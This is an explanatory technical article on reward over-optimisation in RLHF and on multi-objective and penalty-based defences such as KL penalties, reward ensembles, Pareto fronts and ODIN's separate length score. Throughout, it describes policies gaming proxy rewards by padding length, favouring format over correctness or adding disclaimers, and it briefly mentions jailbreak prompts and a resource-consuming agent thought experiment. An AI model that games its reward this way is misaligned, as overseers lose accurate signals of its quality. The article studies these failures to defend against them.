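# Multi-objective rewards, Pareto methods and penalty terms as defences against reward over-optimisation in RLHF

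## How preference training works and what over-optimisation is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a numerical score, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score highly. Developers use RLHF because qualities such as helpfulness or tact are hard to define by rules but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers. However, the score only approximates what people value, so training hard to raise it can make the answers worse even as the score rises. Researchers call this over-optimisation. One family of defences replaces the single score with a separate score for each quality, and adds rules or penalties that stop training from improving one quality by making another worse.

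### From comparisons to a score

The standard pipeline follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The reward model is trained on the pairs of answers in each ranking, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. It is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

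The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ for the one the labeller rejected and $r$ for the reward. Then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose two answers score 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 labellers in 100 would pick the first answer. A gap of 3 gives 95 in 100, and a gap of 0 gives a coin toss. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people actually made come out as probable, by minimising the loss

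$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

With the gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller did pick the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if not.

The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 1.5 means nothing by itself and developers have to choose the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had earlier rescaled its scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

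The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group about 70% of the time. Much of that error comes from disagreement between people, but the score is still only a rough measure of preference, even before anyone optimises against it.

### Training against the score

In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. The language model in this role is the "policy", since it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer. The objective is

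$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy has drifted: take the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, and average that over the answers the policy now writes. In practice the charge falls on each answer as it comes:

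$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the answer's reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It makes the policy less likely to collapse onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

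A score of 2 might be poor on an easy prompt and excellent on a hard one, so the algorithm can't use the raw score alone to decide whether to make an answer more likely. It subtracts a baseline from the score to get the advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. The update makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines the strength of the update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses a second network to estimate the baseline and caps how far one update can move the policy.

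Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Four answers that score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 10, 5, 5 and 0 give the same advantages.

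### The over-optimisation curve

The learned score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Detecting over-optimisation requires a better score that isn't used in training, called the gold reward, which human judges can provide. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarising policies that were allowed to drift different distances from the starting model, then asked labellers to compare their summaries with ones written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

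Tracing the whole curve with human labels would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against each proxy and measured the gold score throughout.

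They optimised in two ways. One was PPO with the KL penalty switched off. The other, best-of-n sampling, involves no training of the policy: draw $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the starting model has a closed form, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for a thousand samples. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting policy's gold score to 0, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold score well:

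$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the early rate of gain and $\beta$ is how fast the gain decays. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$ at its peak and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. For example, with invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gold score of 1.25 and is back at zero by $d = 5$.

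Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they later extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. They say the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

One of their sample prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was 0.90 and its gold score −0.34. (The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a higher gold score than the sponge. Single prompts jump around like this, and the smooth curve only appears in the average over many.)

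This is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues trace the modern wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and the idea to earlier work by Charles Goodhart and Donald Campbell. They see at least two mechanisms behind their curve. The milder one is noise. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, both normally distributed, then selecting on the proxy raises the gold score by half as much as the proxy score on average. Noise of this kind reduces the gain but cannot make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This is their interpretation of the curve; they did not isolate the two effects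 experimentally.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline began later. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. Policy size made little difference, and a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

The KL penalty, the usual defence, did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It only made the policy stop sooner, much as halting the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings. The result fits the findings of Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. When they optimised against a single reward model, a penalty heavy enough to remove over-optimisation also lowered the final gold score considerably.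 A penalty one-twentieth as heavy was enough when they combined it with a cautious score drawn from an ensemble of reward models.

Coste and colleagues later reproduced the pattern with openly available models and with a quarter of the labels flipped. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that skip the separate reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the best attainable gain grows only as about $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence.

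The gold model is still a model, though, and in Gao and colleagues' experiment it had the same architecture as the proxies, so they may have made some of the same errors. The experiment also doesn't measure any gap between what labellers mark as better and what people actually want.

### Keeping the scores apart

Both the proxy and the gold score in that experiment are single numbers, but a labeller who ranks answers weighs several criteria at once. Ouyang and colleagues had to tell their labellers what to prioritise, which was helpfulness to the user for the training data and truthfulness and harmlessness for the final evaluation. A single score depends on a decision like this, but nobody can recover the decision from the score.

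A reward vector lists a separate score for each objective, $(r_1, \dots, r_m)$. Most training algorithms still need one number per answer, and any rule that computes that number from the vector is called a scalarisation. The most common is a weighted sum, $w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_m r_m$.

Take a user who asks how to clear a blocked drain, and four candidate answers with invented scores out of 10:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weights 50/50 | Weights 80/20 |
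|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strongest caustic cleaner, full steps, no warning about fumes | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| B: milder cleaner, full steps, gloves and open window | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| C: the same cleaner, vaguer steps, gloves only | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| D: no method, advice to call a plumber | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

One answer Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates C. A, B and D form the Pareto front because no answer dominates them: switching from any one of the three to another raises one score and lowers the other. In training, the candidates are whole policies, and each policy's score on an objective is its average reward on that objective. The Pareto front is the set of policies for which no alternative scores higher on one objective without scoring lower on another.

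The front rules out only C. Choosing between A, B and D requires a judgement about how much harm to accept for a given amount of help, and the weights are one way to express that judgement. B scores highest with equal weights, and A scores highest with weights of 80/20 in favour of helpfulness. A weighted sum can also rank a dominated answer above one on the front. At 80/20, for example, C scores well above D.

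### A bad measure and a bad rule

Suppose the harmlessness score comes from a model that has learned to give high scores to answers with disclaimers. Answer A with a boilerplate disclaimer at the end now scores 9 on both measures and dominates every other answer in the table. Neither changing the weights nor using a Pareto method will help, because the answer is the best on the recorded scores. A vector with no score for harm has the same problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward misspecification as a proxy that does not preserve the true objective's ranking of answers. Fixing it requires a better measure or an additional one.

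Now suppose both scores are accurate and the developer has set the weights at 80/20. Training moves towards answer A because its high helpfulness score makes up for its harmlessness score of 3 in the weighted sum. A better reward model would not change this. The fix is to change how the scores are combined, for instance by using different weights or requiring a minimum level of harmlessness.

Telling the two failures apart requires the component scores, because the combined score rises in both while the drain advice gets more dangerous. The harmlessness score falls during training if the rule is bad, but holds steady or rises if the measure is bad, in which case only a gold score for harmlessness would show the decline. Gao and colleagues' curve is evidence about bad measures. It has one proxy score and one gold score, with no components, so it cannot show one value crowding out another.

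## What is lost when several values become one score

To study what is lost in a single score, theorists write down the separate values, then work out what happens when training uses only some of them or only their total.

### Leaving a value out

The simplest loss occurs when a value is left out of the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world but can describe only $J < L$ of them to a machine. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing together. The machine keeps increasing a proxy that depends only on the $J$ specified attributes.

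For example, suppose three attributes $a$, $b$ and $c$ share a budget of 3, and the true value is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} + \sqrt{c}$. The proxy counts only $a$ and $b$, so optimisation moves the budget towards them:

| Allocation $(a, b, c)$ | Proxy $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 2) | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 2.45 | 2.45 |

The first move helps because $c$ starts with more than its share, so taking one unit from it loses 0.41 and gains 0.59 elsewhere. The second move takes $c$'s last unit, which loses 1.00 and gains only 0.45. The proxy includes only the gains, so it rises throughout. The true value rises and then falls, as in the over-optimisation curve, even though every measurement here is exact.

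Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, it leaves every omitted attribute at its minimum, because anything above that minimum could still be traded for something the proxy counts. They also show that true utility can end up arbitrarily low if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. This holds, roughly, when pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. In the example above, the minimum is zero, so the true value stops falling at 2.45.

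Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best total is 20, with every attribute at 5. Maximising only revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and leaves nothing for the others, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time the true value eventually fell below its starting level.

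In the three-attribute example, adding $\sqrt{c}$ to the proxy makes it equal to the true value, and optimisation stops at (1, 1, 1). Adding a second score for $a$ instead also gives the proxy three terms, but the new proxy, $2\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, is highest at (2.4, 0.6, 0), where the true value is 2.32, lower than with two scores. A developer with two reward models for helpfulness and none for honesty has the same problem. The second model may reduce measurement error, as reward-model ensembles do, but it won't protect honesty.

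If the designer can't list everything that matters, one remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values. In the example this fixes $c$ at 2, and since $a$ and $b$ already split the remaining unit evenly, the true value stays at 2.83. Another is to let the person keep revising the proxy so that it always contains the attributes where a little more would do the most good. This guarantees improvement over short stretches, as long as the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. In the example, the optimisation would run to (1, 1, 1) and then stop. Both remedies need some knowledge of $c$, the first to hold it fixed and the second to notice that it has become scarce.

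The result also depends on the attributes competing for resources. If the edits that make an answer clearer also make it more accurate, leaving accuracy out of the score does no harm. How often the attributes of an answer compete has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the model.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Adding the missing attribute worked because the proxy then matched the true value exactly. Real proxies don't, so it would help to know how much error is tolerable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict answer. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average true reward and average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

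$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. The robot can raise its proxy reward only by cleaning more of the rewarded rooms, and the most the owner can lose in exchange is a clean kitchen, which is worth no more than one extra clean room.

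This holds while the robot must choose one of eight fixed plans, one for each set of rooms. If it can randomise between plans, it could clean the attic and kitchen on nine days out of ten, on average, and nothing on the tenth. That policy averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward, while cleaning just the attic every day averages 1 on both. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, because the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

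Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. It applies when the set of available policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with every small adjustment to its probabilities. Two rewards can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because those sets contain open sets too.

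The proof is simple for a model answering a single prompt. It uses random mixtures of two policies, one that is best on both the true and proxy rewards and one that is worst on both. Any third policy matches one of these mixtures on true reward and one on proxy reward. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other. A proxy therefore has to get the spacing of its scores right as well as the order. Suppose three answers are truly worth 0, 0.4 and 1, and the proxy scores them 0, 0.6 and 1. The order is correct, but a coin toss between the best and worst answers averages 0.5 on both scales, which is better than the middle answer on true reward and worse on the proxy.

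Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies do always exist when the list of policies is finite, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on a straight line. If they do, any reward that distinguishes the policies can only rank them in one order or its reverse.

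A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so the finite case does not cover it. Adding an objective to its reward therefore does not guarantee that the reward is unhackable. A weighted sum of ten accurate rewards is still hackable if an eleventh quality matters or if one of the weights is slightly wrong. The definition of hackability covers both bad measures and bad rules for combining them, and it treats a tiny misranking the same as a catastrophic one.

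Skalse and colleagues concede that this may be too strict, because a hackable pair might involve a policy that training would never find. They suggest ignoring misrankings below some tolerance or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more forgiving definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when the optimised policy gets less true reward than a base policy. In the budget example, stopping at (1.3, 1.3, 0.4) would not count as hacking, because the true value there is 2.91, which is past the peak but still above the starting value of 2.83. By this standard, an extra objective can help a good deal without making the proxy perfect.

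### Different answers with the same total

Training on only the sum of several scores also loses information, even when each score is accurate. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this profile aliasing in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a maths answer can earn one point each for correctness, format and length. With equal weights, [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0] both total 1, although the first answer is correct but badly formatted and the second is well formatted but wrong.

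GRPO gives answers in the same group the same advantage if their total rewards are equal. Suppose four answers have reward vectors [1, 1, 1], [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 0]. Their totals are 3, 1, 1 and 0, and their advantages are 1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15. Training therefore discourages the second answer, which is correct but messy, as strongly as the third, which is tidy but wrong.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *BalCapRLa*, where they train models to caption images. They score each caption for the accuracy of its claims, its coverage of a reference caption and its language. If GRPO adds these scores before comparing captions, and the other captions in the group stay fixed, a caption's advantage depends only on its total. A caption scoring 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for coverage therefore gets the same advantage as one scoring 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9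 for coverage, if their language scores are equal.

Equal weights are correct if users really are indifferent between the two captions. But one kind of point is often much easier to earn than the other. A model can learn to format an answer long before it learns to solve the problem, and you can't tell from the total which it has learned. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the total reward rose during one stretch of maths training while accuracy fell.

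Wang and colleagues describe a related loss inside the evaluator, which may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. In the maths example, however, the vector contains the difference, and the developer loses it only when adding the vector's components into one score.

### Compromises that no weights select

Some options can never win under a weighted sum. Suppose a model can give three answers, with scores for helpfulness and harmlessness of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). No answer dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If helpfulness has a weight of $w$ and harmlessness $1 - w$, the totals are $w$, $1 - w$ and 0.4. Either $w$ or $1 - w$ is always at least 0.5, so the third answer, a compromise, loses whatever the weights. A compromise of (0.6, 0.6) would win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

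Linear weights cannot favour solutions in the concave parts of a Pareto front, a known limit that Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) cite in *Scalar reward is not enough*. For example, a compromise between solutions scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) can beat both on a weighted sum only if it lies beyond the line joining them, which passes through (0.5, 0.5).

A policy can mix its answers, which weakens the objection. Giving (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the (0.4, 0.4) compromise on both objectives. Language models already sample their answers, so they can easily produce such mixtures. If a policy can mix freely, the Pareto front no longer has dents, and the (0.4, 0.4) policy is no longer on it. With equal weights, the mixture and either answer alone score the same, and a KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of whichever is closest to the starting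 model.

However, averages are the wrong measure when every answer has to be acceptable. The mixture gives half the users a helpful answer that disregards safety and the other half a safe answer that doesn't help. Refusing one user does nothing for another who was harmed by an unsafe answer. If every answer must score at least 0.3 on both objectives, all of the mixture's answers fail and all of the compromise's answers pass.

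A nonlinear rule can express this. Scoring each answer by the lower of its two scores gives 0, 0 and 0.4, so the compromise ranks first. The developer has to apply the rule to each answer before averaging, because applying it to the policies' averages gives the mixture 0.5 and the compromise 0.4, which puts the mixture first again. The lower of two scores is still a single number, so this example counts against weighted sums but not against other scalarisations.

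### Averaging over people

The losses described so far assume that each value has a known score. In RLHF the scores come from people's choices, and the reward model has already combined many people's values before anyone picks a weight. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives the rule the reward model uses to combine them. The paper defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, their mood, or the criterion they had in mind.

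Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant loses 1 unit of value for each of these users, who make up 80% of the total, and gains 10 for each of the other 20%. Mentioning it then adds $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ units per user on average. Yet in 80% of comparisons the labeller picks the answer without it, so training with the Bradley-Terry loss scores that answer 1.39 higher, since $\sigma(1.39) = 0.8$. The score favours the answer that is worse on average because the comparisons record which answer people chose but not how much it mattered to them.

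With more than two answers, the rule that emerges is the Borda count. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter places below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn labeller picks $a$ over $b$. They prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers in exactly this order. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

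*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting theory and machine learning, notes that the Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose three labellers rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by three votes to two, but A gets 6 Borda points and B gets 7, so the reward model scores B higher. Without C in the data, A would score higher. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer sampled. The survey also cites a caution from Dai and Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast space of possible answers and changes as the data comes in.

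Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer. The problems above therefore don't mean that reward models usually get the order wrong. The ranking goes wrong when some answers matter far more to some people than to others, as in the grant example. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Average utility isn't obviously the right target either. Liu and colleagues list a subgroup's utility, personalised utility and a robust aggregate as alternatives, and treat the choice as an open problem.

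Hidden context also arises when labellers judge by different objectives. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, labellers judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. A reward model trained on the pooled data gets no information about which criterion applied to which pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of comparisons separately and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often each model's scores matched people's judgements of which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

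| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, pooled, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pooled model falls between the other two, at a trade-off that nobody chose and that came from the mix of labels. The last row uses a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer and takes a value near the bottom. An answer that is excellent by one criterion and terrible by the other has a wide range, so its cautious score is low. The caution made the difference, since the same model's average scores put the harmful answer ahead 32.1% of the time. These figures describe how the reward models rank answers, and Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on these models.

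A developer who knows which criterion each labeller used could remove one source of hidden context by training two reward models and combining them explicitly. Labellers will still disagree within each criterion, for example about what counts as harmful, so each model would aggregate their judgements by Borda count.

### Is one number enough?

*Reward is Enough* (2021) makes the general case for a single scalar reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising such a reward could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. In their view, one number can already represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a solution to special cases, and prefer a general method that would cover those cases too. They suggest that even a simple reward might be enough in a rich environment. For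 example, an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects might eventually learn to use tools, persuade people to help, or build a company.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that vector rewards are more general than scalar ones. A scalar is a vector of length one, so a method for vectors also handles scalars, while the reverse is not true. They cite the limits of linear weights and add that no scalar can represent some preferences, such as a lexicographic order in which safety always comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties.

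Whether a weighted sum can give safety strict priority over helpfulness depends on what is being ranked. If individual answers get whole-number scores from 0 to 10, then 11 times the safety score plus the helpfulness score reproduces the lexicographic order exactly, with helpfulness only breaking ties in safety. But average scores over a policy can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so no fixed weight is large enough to preserve that order. A developer who wants safety to take absolute priority on average needs something other than a sum.

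Vamplew and colleagues also argue that keeping the scores separate helps developers. An agent that learns from the whole vector can adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas one trained only on the total lacks the information to do so. When something goes wrong, developers can use the components to see which objective was sacrificed. People also disagree about ethics and revise their views, so Vamplew and colleagues expect designers to get the trade-off wrong at first and want a system that overseers can review and adjust. They find the pebble collector alarming because it closely resembles the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes the world's resources to make paperclips.

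Silver and colleagues ask what could produce intelligence, while Vamplew and colleagues also ask what would be wise to build. Vamplew's group accepts that an agent with a scalar reward might develop several internal goals, as animals evolved hunger and thirst under the single pressure to reproduce, but they think it more practical to design those goals in.

For RLHF the disagreement is narrower, because the scores must be combined before each update. A developer can choose how late to combine them and by what rule, and the arguments for waiting are good if the scores cover what matters. Vamplew and colleagues also expect explicit objectives to make rewards easier to specify, but they offer no experiment to support this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies to any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it counts, so no choice of positive weights will protect an attribute that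 has no score.

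## Building separate rewards for separate qualities

To reward several qualities separately, a developer first needs a score for each. The scores can come from people's comparisons or ratings, from a few lines of code, or from another language model, and each source has its own typical errors.

### Where the scores come from

The simplest way to build a reward vector is to train one reward model per quality, for example on the separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. Each model learns any feature that predicts the labellers' choices, including length and layout.

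The two sets of scores also have no common zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that the zero can even differ between prompts. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and a second scores 4 and 0. A rule that takes the lower of each answer's two scores ranks the second answer higher. Subtracting 6 from both helpfulness scores would fit the training data just as well, but the rule would then rank the first answer higher. Eisenstein and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a small loss term that pulls the scores of the two answers in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

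A reward model trained on ratings can score each quality on a fixed scale. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset from NVIDIA, people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a reward model can learn to predict all five ratings. The helpfulness and correctness ratings contain much of the same information, though, because a wrong answer is usually unhelpful too. Complexity and verbosity only describe an answer, so the developer still has to decide whether more of them is good.

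ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, predicts 19 ratings drawn from several datasets. Many of these ratings rose with response length, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from the others. A small gating network then sets a weight for each rating based on the prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about poisons than in a request for a poem. The weighted ratings are combined into a single number, and because the gating network is trained on overall comparisons, it can pick up the same biases as an ordinary reward model.

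A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it. Fine-Grained RLHF, a 2023 method, addresses this for long answers to questions. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) lists its three rewards as relevance, factuality and information completeness. Annotators mark the faulty stretches of text, and the reward models learn to score parts of sentences for relevance, sentences for factuality and the whole answer for completeness. A factuality reward needs to be paired with one like completeness because a model can avoid errors by claiming less. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarisers for factuality alone, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

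Some scores need no training data. Kim and Seo measure repetition by dividing the number of distinct three-word sequences in an answer by the total number. "Open the window open the window" contains four such sequences, three of them distinct, and scores 0.75. The count is exact, but an answer that makes the same point five times in different words can still get the maximum score of 1.

Rubrics are the newest source. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as "recommends opening a window", each with a weight. A language model called the verifier, or judge, marks each criterion as met or not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the marks into a reward as follows:

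$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier marks it as met and 0 if not. Undesirable properties have negative weights. Take weights of 5, 3 and −2, the last for "recommends mixing two cleaners". An answer that meets only the first criterion scores 0.7, and it drops to 0.5 if it also recommends mixing cleaners. The score can go wrong because the verifier misjudges a criterion or because the list leaves something out.

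### ODIN: a separate score for length

Length is the best-known unwanted influence on learned rewards. Labellers tend to choose longer answers, reward models learn this preference, and policies learn to pad their answers. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave length a separate score and then discarded it.

The reward model is Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with two output layers, called heads, that take the same internal features as input. One head produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. Training combines three losses and uses 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked.

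The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum $r_Q + r_L$. It makes the two heads jointly explain the labellers' choices, without fixing which head explains what. The length loss divides the work:

$$L_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r_Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r_L, \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head tracks length perfectly and the quality head doesn't correlate with it at all. Finally, an orthogonality loss penalises any overlap between the two heads' weights, so that they read different directions in the shared features. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both extra losses, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights to rule this out. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives only $r_Q$.

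On test data the quality head's correlation with length was −0.03. It predicted the labellers' choices 69.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model, so it gave up little accuracy. A breakdown by length is less flattering:

| Reward model | Accuracy when labellers chose the longer answer | Accuracy when they chose the shorter one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, quality head | 82.4% | 45.4% |

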